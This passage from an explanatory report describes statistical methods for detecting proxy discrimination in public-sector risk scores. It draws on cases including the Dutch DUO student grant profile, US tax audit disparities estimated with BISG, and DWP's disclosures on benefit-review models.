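P(S = 1 | X) ≥ T

A fixed T would treat groups of different sizes unequally. Suppose T were 0.95 for everyone. For a group that makes up half the population, a region would reach 0.95 if its values were 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be about 614 times as common, so features that reveal small minorities would nearly always pass.

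Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is the number of times more common a region's values must be among members. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region is a member are B times the odds in the whole population. If p is the group's share of the population, this gives

T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group with p = 0.5 and about 0.37 for a group with p = 0.03. In the Adult data, the test flagged household service, Jamaica and Vietnam, but not the United States. It also flagged "husband" and "wife", two values of the family-relationship feature that reveal sex almost perfectly.

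Small regions can look revealing by chance, especially because the test picks the most extreme one. Sharma therefore compares T with a cautious lower estimate of the group's share and ignores values that fewer than 30 people have. If S is an estimate, such as one based on names and addresses, the threshold has to be lower, and the test can't be used on the address.

The test can miss features that reveal a moderate amount about many people. In the earlier example of benefit claims, 80% of the people who had moved house had S = 1, compared with half of all claimants. Having moved was therefore only 4 times as common among people with S = 1, so this feature would pass at B = 19, although the correlation more than doubled its weight in the model. In the Adult data, 88.9% of married people living with a spouse are male, which corresponds to a B of only 3.8, so marital status also passes, even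 though it affects 22,379 people. The test also examines features one at a time. In the example of 101 weak features that together predict S with 98% accuracy, each would pass with a B of 1.5.

A lower B would catch more of these features, and Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation that runs the test. With B = 3, the test flagged education in a dataset of Californian incomes, because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the census category "some other race". Education would have passed at B = 19. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Sharma suggests, as one option, basing B on features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but also build any mistakes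 in that practice into the threshold. A public body could avoid this by having an outsider set B before anyone sees the results.

### Whether a feature predicts the outcome among people with the same S

A feature can reveal S and still be useful for other reasons. A tester can check for this by seeing whether the feature predicts the outcome Y among people with the same S. If it does not, its predictive power came entirely from S, which makes it a proxy under a definition that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve. Federal Reserve economists have studied whether credit scores are proxies in this sense. To run the test with a linear model, the tester fits Y on the feature alone, then on the feature and S together, and compares the feature's weight in the two fits.

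The test requires outcome data as well as S, and its result holds only for the outcome tested. The same feature may be a proxy when a model predicts fraud but not when it predicts long-term unemployment. Sharma considers this dependence on the outcome a weakness because the test ignores how closely the feature tracks S overall. For a public body it may be an advantage, since the justification for using a feature also depends on what the agency wants to predict.

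If the test is applied strictly, a feature passes if it keeps any predictive power of its own. Moving house in the earlier example would pass, even though it got more than half of its weight from S. A tester can avoid this error by reporting both weights instead of only a pass or fail.

Biased records cause a more serious error. If the police record more crime in a neighbourhood because they watch it more closely, living there will predict recorded crime even among people of the same ethnic group. The neighbourhood then passes the test because of the police's choices, and comparing the two weights will not reveal the problem.

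### Whether the model uses a proxy

The tests so far examine data, but a model may ignore a revealing feature or use it harmlessly. Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides on home loans by zip code. Two of its zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. If the bank accepts applicants from the white areas and rejects the others, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it accepts applicants from one white area and one Black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, it still uses zip code but not the information about race that zip code carries.

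A third version of the bank is harder to detect. In white areas, it accepts applicants who show strong interest in a loan and rejects those who show little. In Black areas, it does the opposite, making offers to people who probably won't take them. If interest is unrelated to race, the approval rates can be equal, in which case comparing outcomes would show no disparity, even though the model sorts applicants into white and Black areas and treats the two groups differently.

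Datta and colleagues define proxy use to cover this case. A model has proxy use if some part of its calculation is both associated with S and influential on the output. For a part P, they measure association as

1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(P | S) is the uncertainty about P that remains once S is known, and H(P, S) is the uncertainty about both together. The association between P and S is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is how often the model's decision changes when a person's value of P is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person.

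The search procedure isolates every possible part of the model's code in turn, such as one question or a whole branch in a decision tree. It computes each part's association and influence and lists the parts that exceed both thresholds. A person then decides which of these proxy uses are acceptable.

Datta and colleagues removed sex from the Adult data and trained a decision tree to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Their test picked out the tree's first question, about family relationship, which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the result. Family relationship reveals sex in most cases because two of its values are "husband" and "wife". They also trained a tree on 125 Japanese credit applications, again without sex. The whole model had an association with sex of only 0.005, but its first question, whether the applicant had a job, had an association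 of 0.020. They note that a lender could probably justify that question. The test makes it possible to debate that justification by identifying the question responsible, which a comparison of approval rates would not do.

The method needs the model's code, which vendors and agencies often withhold. It also examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. Deep neural networks have too many possible parts to search.

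There is also a theoretical difficulty. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on what a model computes can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- A model that takes S as an influential input uses S.
- Replacing an input with a formula that computes it exactly does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to S does not use S.

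After a replacement of the second kind, a proxy may cancel out and leave no trace in the outputs. Their own definition avoids the contradiction by depending on how the code is written. As a result, the method can find a proxy in one program but not in another that gives every applicant the same answer, and a developer can hide a proxy by rewriting the code. The method therefore works best when the agency cooperates.

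### Searching a linear model

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a faster search for models in which the score is a weighted sum:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Here a part of the model can include any fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Fractions matter because the whole of one term plus half of another may correlate more strongly with S than either term alone or the full sum of both. Association is the squared correlation between P and S. Influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the score.

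There are infinitely many such parts, so they can't all be tested one by one. Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow. Its length represents how much the variable varies, and the angle between two arrows represents their correlation. The parts that are sufficiently associated with S have arrows inside a cone around the arrow for S. The search looks for the longest of these. An exact solution can be hard to compute, but an approximate version, which overstates influence, took less than a second on their data. If the approximate version finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds, but some of the proxies it flags may be false positives.

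Yeom and colleagues tried the method on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or a perpetrator. The list had eight inputs, including age, earlier arrests and gang membership. The researchers did not have the model, so they trained a linear copy on data about 290,085 people. Parts of the copy with an association of at least 0.01 with race had an influence of up to 0.88. When the threshold was raised to 0.03, the maximum influence fell to 0.11, and at 0.05 it was less than 0.01. They concluded that the model contained only weak proxies. They advise against association thresholds much above 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

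Much of the proxy use they did find came from gang membership. When they exempted this feature as a plausible cause of violence, no remaining part had an association with race above 0.033. This exemption depends on accurate gang records. If officers were quicker to list young Black men as gang members, the score would still reflect that bias, but the test results would no longer show it. The copy also explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, so the real model could use a proxy that the copy didn't capture.

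The second dataset, which described 1,994 American communities, gave very different results. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime from 90 features after removing those that measured race directly. They then measured how closely parts of the model were associated with the difference between the Black and white percentages of each community's population. One proxy, which combined 58 of the 90 features, had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The strongest association for any single feature was 0.73. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with race (0.65) than recorded crime was (0.48).

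Another part of the same model had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the final score, because other terms cancelled most of its variation. Such cancellation can make the definition of proxy use misleading. Suppose a model adds points for one feature that tracks S and subtracts the same number for a nearly identical feature. Each term is a strong and influential proxy, but together they hardly affect anyone's score. A tester who finds a proxy should therefore also check how the complete score differs between groups.

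### Why feature-importance charts can hide a proxy

Agencies and vendors often explain a model with a chart that ranks its features by importance, like the ranking in the Rotterdam alderman's letter. Importance can be calculated in many ways, but most charts show one bar per feature, so they may not reveal a proxy that is spread over dozens of features.

For example, suppose a linear score has one feature with a weight of 0.3 and 20 language features with weights of 0.05 each. All the features have a variance of 1, the language features have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and the chart shows how much variance each term has on its own. The single feature gets 0.3² = 0.09 and each language feature gets 0.05² = 0.0025. The single feature comes first by a factor of 36, and a reader could easily dismiss the language features as trivial. But because they tend to rise and fall together,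 the variance of their sum is

0.05² × (20 + 20 × 19 × 0.5) = 0.525

The language features together vary almost six times as much as the feature at the top of the chart. The journalists who studied Rotterdam's model changed all its language variables at once, which avoided the mistake of judging each one separately.

Methods that measure importance by scrambling a feature have a related problem when two features carry nearly the same information. If the tester scrambles one, the model can still rely on the other, so its predictions may change little and both features may look less important than they are. Scrambling them together would show their joint effect, but the tester has to know which features belong together.

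Charts also show only influence. S has no bar because it is not an input, and the chart does not show which features are associated with it. A tester can add this by calculating the association of S with each feature and with groups of related features.

Explanations of individual decisions can mislead in the same way. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example based on German credit data. A model classifies an applicant called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation is a minimal set of facts about Yahya that guarantees this result for anyone who shares them. It lists five facts, including that he is single and wants the loan for a car, and does not mention gender. But no single woman in the dataset is applying for a car loan, so the explanation fits only men.

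Sonna and Grastien detect such cases by adding known regularities in the population to the analysis and checking whether everyone who fits an explanation has the same S. The result depends on whether the regularities are real. Plenty of single women buy cars, so the rule in this example probably reflects who happened to be in the dataset. A larger dataset might contain women who fit the explanation, and the method would no longer detect a proxy, even if nearly everyone who fit it was still a man.

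### Whether decisions differ at equal risk

None of these tests shows whether the final decisions treat similar people alike. Analysts often check this by regressing the decisions on S and every other recorded feature, and treating any remaining effect of S as a sign of discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, 2019) argue that this method can hide the effect of proxies.

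They illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would compare Black and white workers who both had one, or both lacked one, and might find no difference because it controlled for the rule in dispute. This problem is called included-variable bias. Leaving features out does not fully solve it, because some of them may be legitimate reasons for a decision.

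Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available features, including S.
2. Compare how often each group receives the decision among people with the same estimated risk, without controlling for anything else.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the officials had seen something relevant that is missing from the data.

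A feature can justify a difference only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In *Griggs*, diplomas would have justified little of the difference, because they were poor predictors of performance.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon, so the relevant risk is the probability of finding one. Officers frisked 44% of white pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. They trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 and used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. The table shows the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians, where 1 means no difference.

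| Adjustment | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded features | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | about 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removed most of the disparity, while controlling for risk increased it. One reason is that officers recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Including them in the standard regression reduced the measured disparity. Another reason is that the white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians.

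Officers may have noticed things they did not write down, so Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be more common in one group than another. Even then, Black and Hispanic pedestrians faced more frisks at equal risk. In simulated data where the frisking rule ignored race but responded to irrelevant features, the method recovered the true disparity, which the standard regression almost entirely missed.

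A single figure for each group can hide differences within the group. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Black people more often. Which group appears to fare worse depends on how the tester averages across risk levels. The method also covers only people the police had already stopped. The low rates of weapons among Black and Hispanic pedestrians suggest that officers stopped them on weaker evidence, but this comparison alone can't prove it.

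A tester who applies the method to a risk score needs an estimate of risk that doesn't come from the score. If an agency checks everyone above a threshold and also uses the score to measure risk, people with equal risk receive equal treatment by definition, and the test will never find anything.

Biased labels can make the test fail even when the estimate is independent. In the earlier example of inspectors who recorded errors in an additional 10% of claims from people with S = 1, the true risk was 0.15 for anyone who had moved house and 0.10 for anyone who had not. The recorded risks were 0.25 and 0.20 for people with S = 1, and 0.15 and 0.10 for the others. An official who checked everyone with S = 1 and nobody else would appear to follow a neutral rule of checking all claims with a recorded risk of at least 0.20.

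## Measuring disparity when the agency does not record the attribute

Most tests for proxies need data on the protected attribute S, which many public bodies lack. Some never ask about ethnicity or religion, because they have no use for the answer or because not knowing seems the surest way to avoid discrimination. Others ask, but too few people reply. In the European Union, data protection law also restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and it is still unclear how the AI Act's exception for detecting bias fits with those restrictions.

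An agency that doesn't record the attribute can't show that its score treats groups alike, and people who suspect unequal treatment have little evidence to offer. In the Netherlands, a score for checking student grants stayed in use for more than ten years under these conditions.

### The Dutch student grant score

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. Around 2010 the government saw signs that some students were claiming the higher grant while still living at home. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* describes the resulting change in the law, which lowered DUO's burden of proof, allowed unannounced visits to students' homes, and let DUO fine students as well as reclaim the money.

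From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a score to help decide whom to check. The score came from simple rules, not machine learning, and used only three features: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students on a scale from 0 to 180 and treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. The designers had relied on experience and "common sense", according to Amnesty International, and DUO never evaluated the system.

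Staff then chose which students to visit. They looked at social media and at who else lived at the address, such as relatives. They also considered whether the student lived alone or in student housing, and how large the home was for the number of residents.

DUO employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias over the years, but DUO did not investigate them properly. Nearly all the students who took DUO to court had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. This was a warning sign but weak evidence about selection, because students who sue may differ from others whom inspectors visit. After journalists reported the pattern, the education minister halted the system in June 2023 and commissioned outside research. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Even then, the evidence about students'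 origins was limited to surnames and people's assessments.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided firm figures soon afterwards. The score rated students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Staff picked students with a non-European background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students rated low risk, staff picked this group 1.8 times as often. The minister told parliament that the bias seemed more pronounced than the government had thought.

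An audit of the score alone would therefore have missed much of the disparity. The figures do not show why staff chose as they did. Statistics Netherlands pointed out that the cause could be prejudice, but could also be the work instructions, which, for example, excluded student housing from home visits. If students from migrant families were less likely to live in student housing, that instruction would have directed more visits to them.

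The figures also do not show whether the inspectors' conclusions were correct. DUO could withdraw a grant without hard evidence, sometimes after a few conversations with neighbours, and it lost one in four of the cases students brought. So a higher rate of recorded abuse in one group would have been poor evidence that the group broke the rules more often.

In October 2024 a district court annulled a decision against a student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student for investigation. The next month, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the students. The compensation plan totals €61 million. Amnesty International objects that the government has apologised only for racial discrimination, although the score also penalised vocational students, who are disadvantaged in income and health. Identifying that penalty required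 no outside data because the type of education was one of the score's inputs.

### Linking records through a statistics office

A statistics office can help measure a disparity without giving the agency anyone's ethnicity. DUO had the scores, and Statistics Netherlands knew where students and their parents were born. The office combined these data in a secure environment and released only counts. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines public-sector algorithms, used the counts to calculate the disparities. Neither DUO nor the foundation received the origin of any individual student.

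The counts also show how the three features worked as proxies. Students in vocational education and students who lived within 10 km of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background. Students over 22 were also more likely to have such a background, but the score added points for being young, so age alone would have tended to narrow the gap. Combined with distance, age could widen it, because students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived within a kilometre of their parents, a group that scored high on both features.

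Linkage is probably the most reliable available method because it uses recorded facts about each person, but it can only measure what the statistics office has on file. Statistics Netherlands counts people as having a migration background if they or at least one parent were born abroad. A student with Moroccan grandparents would therefore count as Dutch if the student and both parents were born in the Netherlands, even if an inspector reacted to the student's surname. Birthplace is also not a direct measure of religion.

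Counts are easier to use for a simple rule than for a complex model. DUO's categories allow only 160 combinations of education, age and distance, so a table of students by combination and origin largely shows whom the score affected. A model with hundreds of inputs, like Rotterdam's, has too many combinations for such a table, so the statistics office would need each person's score and would have to compare the groups itself.

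### Searching for disparities without S

Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later examined the DUO score again to find out whether an auditor could have detected the problem without any data on origin. They used a form of clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar features. The method looks for groups that a system treats differently, and leaves it to people to work out who is in them. It has four steps:

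1. Put all the students into one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the outcome of interest varies most. Here the outcome was whether the score labelled a student high risk.
3. Split that cluster into two groups of students with similar features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until another split would make a cluster too small.

To make a split, the program gives each new cluster a centre made up of the most common value of each feature. It assigns every student to the centre that matches the most of their features, then recalculates the centres.

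A search like this will nearly always find some difference, even in random data. The researchers therefore built the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of clusters compared. In simulations, the two precautions together prevented false alarms.

The main analysis covered 214,599 students from 2014. It left out 34,050 students who had no assigned risk level, for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. The program produced three clusters. The researchers then used the counts from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

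| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Labelled high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical education | University only | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly more often 20–50 km | Near |

The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. The method gave similar results for 50,233 vocational students from 2019.

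Anyone with a copy of the rules could have predicted this finding. The program built its clusters from the same three features that determined the score. Since the rules added points for vocational education and for living near one's parents, a cluster of vocational students who lived near their parents was bound to score high. Statistics Netherlands supplied the important fact that many of these students came from migrant families. Without its figures, an auditor would have had to guess the students' backgrounds from the description of cluster 3 and general knowledge. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination and present it as a starting point for experts.

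The clusters also understate the disparity. If students of every origin within a cluster were equally likely to get a high-risk label, the figures in the table would imply a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Statistics Netherlands found a ratio of 2. The comparison is rough because the reference groups differ, but the implied ratio is probably lower because students with a non-European background had riskier combinations of features than other students in the same cluster.

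Clustering can miss disparities. The researchers required each cluster to contain thousands of students, so a small minority could end up in a cluster made up mostly of other students. The method also finds only differences that correlate with the recorded features. If staff had picked students by surname and surnames were not in the data, no set of clusters would have isolated the students affected. A difference in high-risk labels also does not show whether the labels were correct. Only 3,179 students had gone through a manual review, too few for the researchers to base the analysis on actual abuse.

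The approach seems most useful for a model too complex for anyone to read, where the groups with high scores are not obvious in advance. An agency could then ask a statistics office about those groups.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The United States has no equivalent of the Dutch population statistics that researchers can easily link to tax records. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers about race, so it is also hard to tell which racial groups benefit from tax rules. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) cites the deduction for mortgage interest, the most expensive in the income tax code. Because only homeowners can claim it, groups with high rates of homeownership may benefit most. But if Black homeowners pay higher interest rates, they could gain more than their rate of homeownership suggests.

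American researchers, companies and agencies often deal with missing data on race by estimating it from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of a group in the population and adjusts it with two pieces of evidence: how common the person's surname is in each group and how many members of each group live in the person's neighbourhood. If N is the surname, G the neighbourhood and S = 1 means that the person is Black, Bayes' rule gives

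P(S = 1 | N, G) = P(N | S = 1) P(G | S = 1) P(S = 1) / Σₛ P(N | S = s) P(G | S = s) P(S = s)

The sum in the denominator covers both groups, S = 1 and S = 0.

The calculation is easier to follow with odds. Suppose that 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is Black are 12 to 88, or 0.136. If the person's surname is 6 times as common among Black people as among others, the odds rise to 0.82, a probability of 45%. If Black people are also 4 times as likely as others to live in the person's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 3.27 and the probability to 77%. A version of the method also uses first names, which reveal more than surnames about whether someone is Black. If this person's first name is half as common among Black people as among others, the probability falls to 62%.

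Multiplying the two pieces of evidence assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. If Black people with a certain surname mostly live in the same few neighbourhoods, the surname and the address partly repeat the same information, and the formula counts it twice.

The estimates also depend on the source of the name data. Lists of first names by race, for example, come from mortgage applications, and mortgage applicants are probably better off than the typical benefit claimant. The estimates can therefore be wrong for the population an agency wants to study.

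### How estimated race distorts a measured gap

Even correct probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of a disparity. For example, an analyst might count everyone with at least a 90% probability of being Black as Black. In American tax data, only 4.4% of taxpayers reach that threshold, although about 12% of the population is Black. Those who do mostly have distinctive names and live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, so they may not be typical of Black taxpayers.

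Analysts can avoid a cut-off in two ways. They can take weighted averages, in which a person with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. Or they can fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the probability, and take the difference between the predicted outcomes at probabilities of 0 and 1. The two methods can give widely different estimates.

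Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% probability of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% probability. The tax authority audits 26 people in the first set and 14 in the second. The weighted average gives an audit rate of 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for the rest, a gap of 0.72 percentage points. The straight line gives a gap of 2 points. Which of them is right depends on facts that the data do not contain:

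| | If audits depend only on race | If audits depend only on names and neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate in the 80% set | 3% of Black taxpayers, 1% of others | 2.6% of everyone |
| Audit rate in the 20% set | 3% of Black taxpayers, 1% of others | 1.4% of everyone |
| True gap | 2 points | 0.72 points |
| Weighted average | 0.72 points (too low) | 0.72 points (correct) |
| Straight line | 2 points (correct) | 2 points (too high) |

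The weighted average is too low in the first case because it counts some of the audits of Black taxpayers towards the rate for others, and vice versa. The straight line is too high in the second case because it attributes to race the whole effect of living in certain neighbourhoods or having certain names.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, give general formulas for both errors. If D is the true gap, Y the outcome and b the estimated probability, then in a large sample

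weighted average = D − E[Cov(Y, S | b)] / Var(S)

straight line = D + E[Cov(Y, b | S)] / Var(b)

E is an average over the population, Var is variance, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first covariance is positive if Black people are audited more often than other people with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if people with a higher estimated probability are audited more often than others of the same race. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two results. If they have opposite signs, both results err in the same direction, so the true gap lies outside the range between them.

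To check the signs, analysts need to know the race of some people, but a small part of the population can be enough. They might get this information from a survey or by matching names to another public file. The same formulas work for other measures of disparity. To measure a gap in false positive rates, for example, analysts use only people without the outcome.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

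In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues applied this approach to about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents. If any of the three was missing, as happened for 27% of returns, they used the others.

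They then matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where many voters state their race. The estimated probabilities were roughly correct, though somewhat too low for people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. Both covariances were positive, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The weighted average put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight line gave a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The researchers found similar gaps when they estimated race from geography alone, and in other years between 2010 and 2018. Bounds from an earlier method, which requires no assumption about the two covariances, did not show which group the IRS audited more.

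The IRS does not use race or place of residence when it selects taxpayers for audit. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but together these accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the main analysis. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of those who were Black and 1.04% of those who were not. This difference accounted for around 70% of the gap, though other ways of dividing the gap put the share between 32% and 83%. The difference was greatest among unmarried men with dependants, where the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men.

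These audits can be a serious burden even for people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS conducts nearly all of them by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit ends. Someone who does not reply in time usually loses the credit.

### How the choice of target produced the gap

The IRS might have audited Black claimants more often because they underpaid more tax. To test this, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS had selected taxpayers at random rather than on suspicion and checked almost every line of their returns. Black claimants did underpay by more on average, but among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

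The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the number of EITC audits constant. The simulations ranked claimants either by the total tax they had underpaid or by wrongly claimed credits only, which is the stated aim of the IRS's main programme for EITC audits. For each target, one version used the true amounts from the research audits, which the IRS could not know in advance, and another used a model's predictions.

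| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underpaid tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reversed the disparity. The largest underpayments came from claimants with substantial business income who reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. But by the weighted estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16.3% of others. One likely reason is that Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and the rules do not let people claim the child of a partner they live with but have not married, even if they help to support the child. A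 system designed to detect wrongly claimed credits will mostly find mistakes about children.

The label here was accurate, unlike the hospital programme's label, which used cost to measure illness. Wrongly claimed credits are a real loss, and US law requires agencies to measure improper payments. But the IRS still needs a reason to pursue this loss ahead of larger ones from the same group of taxpayers. In the simulations, audits chosen by predicted total underpayment found $10,164 per return on average, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted credit errors.

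Cost partly explains which returns the IRS audits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with about $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS switched targets but did the same number of audits, the share of audits on returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the total cost would rise almost tenfold. With a fixed budget, it would have to audit fewer people.

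Proxies may explain part of the remaining gap. The gap was 1.08 points when the simulation selected people by their true credit errors and 1.75 when it used predicted errors, so Black claimants were audited more than their actual errors would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some features, such as stand-ins for child custody or parental status, may predict errors better for one race than for the other. They can't confirm this for the real system because the IRS keeps the details of its model secret. The evidence that the target is the main cause is also indirect, but it is strong, because the simulated model for credit errors used much the same data as the IRS and produced a similar disparity.

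To find this cause, the researchers needed estimates of race, randomly selected audits and a comparison of possible prediction targets. They could not have found it from a list of the features in the IRS's model. Even if an auditor had found and removed every strong proxy for race, the agency might still have pursued the same mistakes, which Black claimants make more often.

### What DWP has disclosed

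In Britain, the opposition MP Ben Spencer sought similar figures for benefits. On 9 October 2026, he asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. Those rates would have allowed a first check of whether the models flagged some groups more often and whether the flags were equally accurate across groups.

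The answer on 22 October, which UK Parliament published, gave no rates for any group. In it, DWP denied that such models refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The rest covered other matters, including a plan to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31, up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, and a fall in benefit fraud to 2.2%.

Four weeks later, news broke of DWP's live test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK, the department said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the system could disadvantage some claimants. The October answer may still have been accurate, because a model that picks claims for review does not necessarily refer anyone for a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people receive the correct amount, and that a case may involve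 an underpayment or an innocent mistake as well as fraud. To cover such a model, an MP would have to ask about claims that a model selects for any kind of check.

Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* describes an earlier hearing at which officials said this programme's AI system for targeted case reviews would use details from past cases. They admitted that the system had some bias but said it was still at an early stage of learning.

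DWP may be unable to calculate all the rates that Spencer requested, because so few of the people its advances model flagged had answered the equality questions. It could ask the Office for National Statistics to link review selections to census answers on ethnicity, religion and disability, and to return only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for DUO. Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses would be a weaker substitute in Britain, because many Black Caribbean and white British families share surnames.

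A live test is a good time to collect this evidence. If DWP also reviewed a random sample of claims, as it does for advances, and linked both sets, it could compare how often the model selects each group with how often that group's claims are wrong.

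## Removing a proxy, adjusting it, or using the protected attribute openly

An agency that finds a proxy in its model can delete the feature, correct its weight or change its values. It can also go the other way and give the model the protected attribute S as an input. The earlier example of benefit claims shows how these remedies differ. The probability of an error in a claim was

Y = 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.10S

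where X is 1 for people who had recently moved house. The table shows the scores under each approach. The average error is how far a score typically lies from the person's actual risk.

| | Claimants | Model uses X and S | Model uses X only | Model uses neither | Corrected weight on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, S = 1 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Moved, S = 0 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
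| Did not move, S = 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Did not move, S = 0 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Gap between group averages | | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average error | | 0 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.05 |

### Deleting the feature

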